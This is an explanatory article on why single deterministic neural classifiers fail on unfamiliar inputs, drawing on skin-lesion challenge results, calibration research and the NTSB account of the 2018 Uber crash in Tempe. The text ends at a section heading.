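# When a single deterministic model fails on an unfamiliar input: medicine and self-driving cars

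## Point predictions, unfamiliar inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a program that gives each input, such as a photograph of a mole or a frame from a car's camera, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by running labelled examples through it and adjusting the weights until its outputs mostly match the labels. In use, the network will sometimes receive an input unlike any of those examples. It still produces a label, and often nothing in the output shows that this label is less reliable than the others.

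In 2016 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which publishes images of skin lesions for research, released 900 training images in two classes, melanoma and nevus (an ordinary mole), according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*. The 2017 edition added seborrheic keratosis, a harmless waxy growth. A classifier with only the two 2016 labels can only call a seborrheic keratosis "melanoma" or "nevus", and both are wrong. "Melanoma" may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. "Nevus" does no harm here because the growth is harmless, but the same answer for a cancer missing from the list could delay treatment by months.

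The problem also appeared on a larger scale in ISIC's 2019 challenge. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) describe how 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images of eight diagnoses. The 8,238 test images also included conditions absent from training, such as scars, eczema and psoriasis, for which the teams had a ninth label, "not trained". The best 25 entries used it correctly for 11% of the untrained images on average, roughly what random guessing among nine labels would achieve. They assigned 47.1% of those images to a cancer, most often basal cell carcinoma, probably because it is pink, as were most of the untrained lesions. The winning entry recognised 1.6%, although its team had collected extra pictures of warts, cysts and healthy skin for this purpose. Dermatologists identified 26% of the untrained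 conditions, compared with 6% for the algorithms.

Adding the missing labels helps only up to a point. In the dermatology records used in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021), 26 common conditions made up around 80% of cases and hundreds of rarer ones made up the rest, some with a single case each. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Dermoscopic Image Classification* (2021) concludes that nobody can train a model on every skin disease. A classifier will therefore routinely meet rare conditions, even though each one is unusual. Standard test scores can hide this. *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification* counts 2,047 images of unknown conditions in the 2019 test set, a quarter of the total. *Calibration-Aware Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion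 Diagnosis* reports results on the same test set with all of them removed. That is a fair way to compare accuracy on eight diagnoses, but the score doesn't measure how a model handles the other quarter of the images.

The training distribution is the pattern of inputs and labels from which the training examples come, including which conditions appear, how often, on what skin and through what camera. Distribution shift is a difference between that pattern and the data the model receives in use. An unfamiliar, or "out-of-distribution", input is one unlike those the model was trained on.

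An image can be unfamiliar even when it shows a disease on the model's list. The top 25 entries in the ISIC challenge correctly labelled 71% of pigmented melanomas but only 46% of melanomas without pigment, though melanoma was one of the diagnoses they could choose. Guha Roy and colleagues also distinguish unfamiliar inputs that are near the training distribution from those that are far from it. A photograph with no skin in it is far from the distribution and comparatively easy to detect, while a type of rash missing from the training data is nearer and harder to detect.

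### What a classifier can output

The simplest output a model can give is a point prediction, a single label or number with no indication of how far to trust it. Most networks that predict a label first compute a probability for every possible label, say 0.9 for melanoma and 0.1 for nevus. The program then returns the label with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence score.

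The probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed classes, so none is left for "neither". In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) give the example of a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. They point out that an even split between the two classes is very unlikely, because the bird's features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, which moves the probability to "cat".

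Even an output of 0.5 and 0.5 is ambiguous. Half of all lesions with this appearance may be melanomas, or the training data may have contained nothing like this lesion, in which case the figure has no basis. To tell these apart, a user needs an output that also shows how uncertain the probabilities are. Suppose four networks, trained separately on the same images, each give a probability of melanoma. All four return 0.5 for one photograph, but they return 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for another. The average is 0.5 both times, so anyone who saw only the average would treat the two patients alike.

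In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) define an ordinary probabilistic classifier as a function from an input to one probability distribution over the labels, $h: X \to P(Y)$. A second-order model instead maps the input to a distribution over such distributions, in $P(P(Y))$, or to a set of distributions over the labels, called a credal set.

### Noise in the picture and gaps in the training

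The uncertainty about the two photographs above comes from different sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the observation, and more training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more suitable data would reduce it.

A photograph of a mole may be so blurred that it loses the outline that would have helped to tell melanoma from nevus, and more training images will not restore that outline. The photograph of the seborrheic keratosis can be sharp, but the two-label classifier was trained on no examples of the condition. Adding such examples, like the 254 in the 2017 training set, reduces this second kind of uncertainty.

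Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, turned the distinction into something a vision system can compute. Their network outputs both a prediction $\hat{y}$ and an estimate $\hat{\sigma}^2$ of the noise in it. They run it $T$ times, each time switching off a random selection of its internal parts, so that each run amounts to a slightly different set of weights. The total uncertainty is then approximately

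$$\mathrm{Var}(y) \approx \left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{y}_t^2 - \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{y}_t\right)^2\right] + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\hat{\sigma}_t^2$$

The bracket measures how much the runs disagree and represents epistemic uncertainty. The last term is the average noise estimate and represents aleatoric uncertainty. Kendall and Gal wrote the formula for numerical predictions, but it also works for a yes-or-no label if $p(1-p)$ replaces the noise estimate. For the four networks that all return 0.5, disagreement is 0 and noise is 0.25. For the four that return 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, disagreement is 0.16 and noise is 0.09. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so only the split between the two terms shows that the second photograph needs a different response.

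With one fixed set of weights, every run on a given input produces the same $\hat{y}$, so the bracket is zero for every input, familiar or not. Because that zero reflects a missing measurement, it is not evidence that the training data covered the case.

A blurred photograph can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Gawlikowski and colleagues classify a blurred picture of a dog as distribution shift, which they count as uncertainty in the model. But blur also destroys detail that no training can restore. If the training set for a melanoma classifier held only sharp pictures, the network also had no chance to learn how often lesions that look like this when blurred turn out to be melanomas. Training on blurred examples would reduce that part of the uncertainty.

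Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, go further and call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the model and the features it receives. Uncertainty that is irreducible given a phone snapshot may disappear with a magnified image. Two systems' "epistemic" scores are therefore not directly comparable, but the practical question behind the split, whether more data or a better image would help, still applies.

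### What "single" and "deterministic" each mean

A single deterministic model has one fixed set of learned weights and always gives the same output for the same input. These are separate properties, and people often blame the wrong one when the model fails.

A network that always gives the same output for the same input can still be built to flag uncertain predictions, so determinism is not itself the fault. One approach records where the training images fall in the network's internal feature space, then checks how densely they cluster around a new image. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) presents such a method, which needs only one pass through one network. Gillis and Trappenberg place these methods in the top tier for detecting unfamiliar inputs, with much less computation than running several networks.

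Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, also found that these methods detect unfamiliar inputs well but were poorly calibrated under distribution shift. (If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability turn out as predicted.) *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) notes that these methods typically cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Still, they show that a model can give repeatable outputs and also signal doubt.

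Whether randomness helps a model detect unfamiliar inputs depends on what the random draws represent. Kendall and Gal describe a classifier that adds random noise to its scores before converting them to probabilities, then averages over many draws. If the classifier's weights stay fixed, the draws represent only noise in the picture, and Kendall and Gal state that this kind of uncertainty alone is not enough to identify examples from outside the training data.

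Using a single model raises a different problem. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same procedure on the same data produce models with different weights. These models can be nearly interchangeable on familiar inputs, and the developer picks one with no reason to prefer it to the others. Researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data do not determine which of the many models that fit them well is right.

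*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) shows this with models that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The models were all trained with the same recipe, on images from four types of camera. Their calibration was almost the same on those four types, but on a fifth type, absent from the training images, their calibration curves differed markedly and their accuracy varied more from model to model. If a hospital had installed one of these models and then bought the fifth type of camera, the ordinary test results would not have shown whether its model was one of the better or worse ones on that camera. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extends the concern to medical imaging research more broadly, where a claimed improvement over a rival method may partly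 reflect a lucky random start.

Using several models exposes such disagreement but doesn't guarantee good performance on unfamiliar inputs. The top three entries in the 2019 ISIC challenge were all ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, and they also did badly on the conditions they hadn't been trained on.

### From an unfamiliar input to a catastrophic failure

Most wrong labels do limited damage. A catastrophic failure is an error that causes death or serious injury before anyone can correct it. A missed cancer may be catastrophic if nobody looks again in time, but an unnecessary biopsy normally isn't. esanum's *Skin cancer detection apps disappoint in rare lesion recognition* describes a 2021 conference study in which Lloyd Steele of Queen Mary University of London and his colleagues tested a certified, publicly sold app. The app rated as low-risk 5 of 28 images of Merkel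 cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer, and 8 of 35 images of melanoma without pigment. A second model, available only for research, did not list Merkel cell carcinoma among its five most likely diagnoses for any of the 28 images, which suggests that its training data may not have included the disease. The study used a set of images, so it shows how dangerous errors could arise but does not show that they injured anyone.

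The argument that links point predictions to catastrophe has three steps:

1. A model in use receives an unfamiliar input and returns a wrong prediction.
2. Nothing flags the error. The output is a bare label, or comes with a high confidence score.
3. A person or a machine acts on the prediction, and the harm is done before anyone can reverse the action.

In an early version of this argument, Kendall and Gal cited a fatal crash in May 2016 involving an assisted driving system, and wrote that assigning high uncertainty to the erroneous prediction would "likely avoid disaster". Their experiments tested image labelling and depth estimation, so the remark about the crash is a conjecture. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) describes the mechanism this would require. High uncertainty triggers a fallback in a car, such as handing control to a human, and passes the case to a doctor in a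 clinic.

For a particular accident, any step in this explanation may be false. The input may have been ordinary, since models also make mistakes on familiar data. The model may have produced a low confidence score that other software discarded or a person ignored, in which case a better estimate of uncertainty would have changed little. Or the uncertainty estimate might have been too low.

The third step depends heavily on how much time is available. A dermatologist who receives a doubtful result can examine the lesion again the following week. A car at motorway speed may have a second or two to respond, and a warning helps only if the car can still act safely when it arrives.

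## Why a neural network can be confident and wrong

A low confidence score could warn a doctor or a car's software about a wrong prediction, but networks often give high scores to unfamiliar inputs. They do so partly because of how they calculate the score and partly because of what they learn from their training examples.

### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of a classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit. A logit can be positive or negative, and a higher one counts in favour of its class. The softmax function then converts the $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

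$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Dividing by the total of the exponentials makes the probabilities add up to 1, leaving no probability for "none of these". Khoshsirat (2020), in *Quantifying Uncertainty from Different Sources in Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, notes that the same constraint applies during training, when the network can raise the probability of the right class only by lowering the others.

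Softmax also discards information. If every logit rises or falls by the same amount, the probabilities do not change. Logits of 12 for melanoma and 10 for nevus give melanoma a probability of 88%, and so do logits of −10 and −12. Both classes have low logits in the second case, but a user who sees only the probabilities cannot tell the two cases apart.

A self-driving car's network has the same difficulty with road users missing from its list of labels. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that many datasets contain no electric scooter riders, and they expect a network to classify such a rider as a pedestrian. That label may be enough to make the car brake, but a scooter usually moves faster than a pedestrian, so the car could misjudge where the rider will be a second later. Some wrong labels are harmless. If a network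 mistakes an unfamiliar stop sign for another sign that requires stopping, the car still stops.

Softmax treats an added "other" class as one more listed class, and the network learns it only from the examples that developers supply. The winning team in the 2019 skin-lesion challenge added such a class and still missed nearly all the conditions its network had not been trained on. Khoshsirat instead replaced softmax with a function whose outputs need not add up to 1, and used them to look for misclassified images. On a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the share of errors caught rose from 85.8% to 87.6%, and false alarms fell from 9.5% to 8.2%. On a similar set with 100 classes, the method caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The test covered only mistakes on familiar classes, so it is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones, but the small gains suggest that requiring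 outputs to add up to 1 is only part of the problem.

Confidence can also rise as an input moves away from the training data. With two classes, only the difference $d$ between the logits matters, and softmax reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose a linear model tells melanoma from nevus by one measurement, the width of the lesion relative to the average, and the logit difference $d$ equals this measurement. Nearly all the training lesions lie between −2 and 2. At 2, the model gives melanoma a probability of 88%. If someone enters a width in the wrong unit and the measurement comes out as 10, $d$ is also 10 and the probability exceeds 99.99%. This is higher than the probability for almost any real lesion, even though no training example resembled this input.

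### Why ReLU networks become confident far from the data

Deep networks are more complicated than this, but many behave the same way far enough from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved this for networks that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

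Each internal unit of such a network is either on or off for a given input. As long as the pattern of on and off units stays the same, every logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. Each pattern has its own weights and constants. A finite number of units can form only finitely many patterns, which divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Each logit is therefore a piecewise linear function of the input (or, because of the constants, piecewise affine).

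Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$, which traces a straight line outward from zero. The regions are convex, so once the line leaves one it cannot enter it again. With only finitely many regions available, the line must reach a last one and stay there. In that region the logit for class $k$ is $\alpha (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ holds the weights and $a_k$ is the constant. If class $k$ has the largest value of $v_k \cdot x$, its probability is

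$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k)\cdot x + a_l - a_k}}$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the constants become negligible and every exponent goes to $-\infty$, so the sum approaches 0 and the confidence approaches 1, as in the linear model.

The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network, and the result holds for almost every direction. The theorem covers the usual layers of image classifiers from that period, but not attention layers, the central component of the newer transformer networks, because they are not piecewise linear. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks have low confidence far from the training examples, because their logits shrink with distance until all classes get nearly equal probabilities.

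The theorem's most important limit is that it does not guarantee high confidence on any valid image, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum and so an image cannot be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tested what happens in practice by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplanes and birds, the median factor was 8.1. Most of the resulting inputs were no longer valid images, but after the researchers moved the pixel values back into the valid range, 99.9% of the predictions still had a confidence above 95%.

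They also gave the CIFAR-10 network real photographs of house numbers, for which all ten labels are wrong. Its average confidence was 80%, compared with 95% on its own test images. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of the test images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. These photographs lie well within the valid range, so the distance described in the theorem cannot explain the result.

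Different training can reduce the problem for some inputs. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network on noise images as well as photographs, with a penalty for high confidence on the noise and on slightly altered versions of it. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on the original task. But average confidence stayed at 76% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with different classes. Training on noise thus did nothing for the unfamiliar pictures that were more similar to the training photographs, and similar inputs are the harder case in dermatology too. The new network still reached 99.9% confidence on scaled-up noise, though the median scaling factor needed rose to 45.3.

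### Shortcuts that work only in the training data

A network can also be wrong because it learned to rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue that many seemingly separate failures of deep learning are symptoms of this problem.

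Dermatologists sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they suspect is cancerous. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, cites a 2019 study by Winkler and colleagues of a skin-lesion network that relied strongly on these ink marks. The marks are informative, since a doctor who draws one may know things that the photograph does not show. The most accurate possible model for that collection of images would therefore use the ink. Training on more images of the same kind would only strengthen the network's reliance on the marks, and using them would improve its score on a test set from the same source. But the network is meant to help with diagnosis, so in use it will often receive the photograph before anyone has marked the skin.

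A shortcut can outweigh the evidence in the lesion itself and produce a confident error, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the appearance of a melanoma gives a logit difference of 1 in favour of melanoma, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. If the network has also learned that lesions without ink markings are usually harmless, the missing ink might contribute −3. The total is then −2, and the network classifies the lesion as a nevus with 88% confidence.

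Such a photograph may look ordinary. The training data may contain thousands of unmarked lesions, so a program that checks whether an input resembles the training images could accept this one, even though the relationship between the ink and the disease has changed. Chest X-ray models can fail in a similar way when they rely on cues specific to one hospital.

Backgrounds and textures can serve as shortcuts too. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises research in which networks gave different predictions for the same object in different surroundings, because they had learned easier features instead of the object's own. It adds that learning methods cannot do much about this if all the collected images share a bias, such as similar backgrounds. A developer would need pictures in which the shortcut and the label do not occur together, such as unmarked melanomas and marked moles.

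### Equal test scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data with the same procedure often have different faults, so shortcuts don't come only from the training data. In one experiment they trained copies of BERT, a language model, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The copies differed only in the random numbers that set their starting weights and the course of training. All of them scored between 96.0% and 96.5%, but they varied considerably in how much they relied on stereotypes about gender and occupation.

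This is the underspecification described earlier. Training compares models only by their average error on data like the training data, so it cannot select a model that relies on the disease over one that relies partly on something else.

Chance in training also explains why the retinal models described earlier varied more in accuracy on a fifth, unfamiliar type of camera. D'Amour and colleagues took ten copies of a network already trained on everyday photographs and trained each one further (fine-tuned it) on photographs of retinas, changing only the random starting weights for this step. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

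Small samples also produce variation, and there were only 287 images from the fifth camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set. D'Amour and colleagues accounted for this with a statistical test, which gave $z = 2.47$ and a one-sided $p$-value of 0.007. If the copies varied equally on both sets, a difference at least this large would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 repetitions. This is good evidence that changing the camera exposed differences between the copies, but it covers only one camera and does not show how many patients would have received a different diagnosis.

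The evidence for a second medical network, which classified skin conditions, is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues again made ten copies and compared their accuracy by skin type, on a six-point scale from very pale to very dark. For type IV, with 798 images, their accuracy varied more than chance would easily explain ($p = 0.03$). For types II, III and V, the variation was consistent with chance. One result at this level among four tests could be a coincidence, and D'Amour and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

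ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, allowed a more precise measurement of the effect. Fifty copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, had an average accuracy of 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was almost no help in predicting its accuracy on such corrupted images. Pairs of copies also disagreed on 50.9% of the photographs in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with 24.5% of ordinary photographs of the same classes.

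A developer who keeps only one of the fifty copies loses this information. On an ObjectNet photograph, another copy would give a different label about half the time, but the user sees one label and one confidence score. Both copies could give their labels high scores, because softmax computes each score from one network's logits alone.

Comparing several copies can reveal errors that depend on chance in training, but it can miss errors that all the copies share. In the ink example, the training data favour the shortcut, so every copy may learn it and give the same wrong answer.

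### What temperature scaling corrects

Networks can be overconfident on familiar data too, and there developers have a simple and effective correction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the large networks of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but had less trustworthy scores. They measured this by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

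$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. If half the predictions have 90% confidence but 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% confidence and 60% accuracy, the ECE is 5%. A 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 4.9% for an old five-layer network.

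The training objective is a likely cause of this overconfidence. The usual penalty for each example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the penalty by making its logits more extreme, which raises $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 and beyond. In one training run that Guo and colleagues followed, this penalty rose on test data while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%, so the network's probability estimates were getting worse even as it picked labels more accurately. They caution that their experiments do not prove what causes the overconfidence.

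Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A developer keeps the trained weights fixed and chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest penalty on a set of labelled images held back from training. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them further apart. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the predicted label and the accuracy stay the same. On CIFAR-100, adjusting $T$ alone cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

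In the two-class example, a temperature of 2 has the following effect:

| Logit difference | Confidence with $T = 1$ | Confidence with $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 20 | over 99.9999% | 99.995% |

The correction is large for the familiar input in the first row and small for the distant input in the second. The input in the third row is twice as far out as the second, and its confidence after the correction is what the second input's was before it. Hein and colleagues point out that in ReLU networks generally, a large enough input still brings the confidence as close to 1 as before, however high the temperature. With two classes, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of inputs by confidence unchanged, so a wrong answer that ranked above correct ones still does.

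Guo and colleagues state that their method assumes the images used to choose $T$ come from the same distribution as the images in later use. Suppose a hospital calibrates a model on images from its own camera, and 800 of every 1,000 predictions with 80% confidence are correct. With a new camera, only 550 of every 1,000 predictions at that confidence might be correct. The model would still report 80%, because its calculation doesn't take into account how often it is right with the new camera. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) confirmed that good calibration on familiar images does not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. They found that the ECE after temperature scaling grew markedly with the strength of the distortion.

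Even on familiar data, calibration only measures whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies on average. Ovadia and colleagues note that a program could be perfectly calibrated by giving every input the overall frequency of each class. If 10% of a clinic's lesions were melanomas, the program would report a 10% chance of melanoma for every lesion, which would not help a doctor decide whom to treat.

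### Newer models with more pretraining

Much of this evidence comes from networks that researchers trained from scratch on one fairly small collection. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a network already trained on a very large, general collection, and fine-tune it for their task. D'Amour and colleagues included an early example, BiT, which was first trained on 300 million images. Its copies disagreed less than the ResNet-50 copies, but disagreement still rose from 9.4% on ordinary photographs to 25.3% on ObjectNet.

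Neural networks are not always overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older designs with three from the early 2020s that had more extensive pretraining. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than an older transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher ECE (9.4% versus 3.8%).

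That underconfidence helped when the images changed. On ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs in the same classes, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points, while that of the older ones rose by 1.6 to 5.1. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift still raises confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. Because the newer networks started out underconfident, this brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. A larger shift could still make them overconfident.

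Temperature scaling can remove this margin. To correct underconfidence on familiar images, a developer must set the temperature below 1, which raises the confidence scores on all images. For the newer network EVA, scaling increased the ECE by 1.8 points at the second-strongest level of image corruption and by 3.4 points at the strongest. A hospital that carefully calibrated such a model on its own images could therefore get less reliable confidence scores after a severe shift than if it had not calibrated the model.

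The advantage also did not carry over to medicine. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned some of the networks on 10,015 skin-lesion images and then added blur, noise, black corners and other defects to test images. For every design, including the newer ones, calibration error rose along with the error rate. They infer that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures rather than from the design. Medical images look very different from everyday photographs, and medical datasets are usually much smaller.

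In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results for pretraining. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new mammography scanners, chest X-rays from other hospitals and different tissue stains. Models fine-tuned from foundation models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data. The two studies are compatible, because a pretrained model can be better calibrated than one trained from scratch and still get worse as the images change. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that adding a few unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, to the calibration set improved the calibration of single models under shift. Improvements under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

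These results all concern changes in the appearance or frequency of classes that the model already has, not cases where the right answer is missing from the list. Vision-language models compare a picture with written labels, so a user can add a class by typing its name. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average ECE of 4.4% over ten collections for one such model without further training, with values from 1.6% to 9.1%. But softmax still divides a total of 1 among the typed labels, so a disease that nobody thought to include gets no probability.

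## How prediction errors became crashes in automated driving

In a self-driving car, a classifier labels objects, and other programs use the labels to predict where the objects will go, choose a path for the car and decide whether to brake. Whether a wrong label leads to a crash therefore also depends on those programs. Official investigations describe some of these programs in enough detail to trace an error from the sensors to the brakes.

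### From sensor readings to the brakes

The best example is the system that Uber was testing in Arizona in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, examined its design and data after a fatal crash. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software worked roughly as follows:

1. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with reflected laser light) scanned the surroundings.
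2. The software picked out objects, tracked them and gave each one a label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant an unknown object.
3. It assigned most objects a goal that was typical of their label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions, to generate several possible paths.
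4. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the car's planned speed or direction.
5. The steering, throttle and brakes carried out the plan, within a limit on how hard the software could brake.

If the labelling stage passes on only its best guess, the later stages lose information they could have used. Suppose a classifier gives an object in the next lane a 50% probability of being a vehicle, 30% of being a bicycle and 20% of being a pedestrian. Suppose also that 1% of vehicles in that position would move into the car's lane, along with 10% of bicycles and 60% of pedestrians. (All these numbers are invented.) A path predictor that receives only the label "vehicle" puts the risk at 1%. One that receives all three probabilities can weight each possibility:

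$$P(\text{enters lane}) = \sum_k P(k)\,P(\text{enters lane} \mid k) = 0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.155$$

The risk is now 15.5%, which might be enough reason to slow down. Information can be lost in the same way at the next stage, if the planner receives only the most likely path and not a less likely one that ends in a collision. The weighted calculation still depends on sensible probabilities. If the classifier wrongly gives "pedestrian" almost no probability, the calculated risk falls back to a few per cent or less.

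Passing on only the top label can also make small changes look large. If the probability of "vehicle" falls from 41% to 39% between frames while "bicycle" rises from 39% to 41%, the probabilities have hardly changed, but the label switches to "bicycle". Any later program that treats a new label as a new object will then discard the object's history.

### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

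The car recorded what its software was doing, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary; not in the car's way |
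| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
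| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around; braking suppressed for 1 second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had slowed slightly before the emergency, but for a right turn at the next junction, not because of the pedestrian.

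The sensors detected the woman in good time, but for more than four seconds the software never predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Whenever the software changed her label, it stopped using her tracking history. Without earlier positions to compare, it could not detect that she was moving from left to right, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was, outside the car's path. When a label lasted long enough for a little history to build up, the software assigned her the goal associated with that label. For a vehicle or a bicycle in the left lane, the goal was to continue along that lane, which also kept her predicted position outside the car's path.

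At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software reclassified the pedestrian again, as a bicycle with no tracking history. It finally detected the danger because she was now in the car's lane, where a bicycle travelling along the lane was an obstacle.

Even with a correct label, the software might not have predicted that the pedestrian would cross. It assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could predict that they would cross using only their observed speed and direction, and only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for jaywalking.

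It is unclear whether the woman was an unfamiliar input. Neither NTSB document describes the classifier's training images or gives its confidence scores, so there is no direct evidence that people pushing bicycles at night were missing from its training data. Uber's cars had already driven this route about 50,000 times. Its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking during tests, but the system had no rule for predicting it.

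The software labeled objects it could not identify as "other", and it gave the woman this label several times. The label was in principle a useful way to express doubt, but the path predictor assigned no goal to such objects, treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It did this even though an unidentified object on a road could be a plastic bag or a person. Better uncertainty estimates from the classifier would have made little difference as long as the next program treated unknown objects this way.

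The changing labels were another sign that the classification was uncertain. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, a simple check that counted label changes could have marked the object as uncertain and slowed the car. Nobody has tested whether such a check would have prevented this crash or how often it would have slowed the car unnecessarily.

### Why the car did not brake

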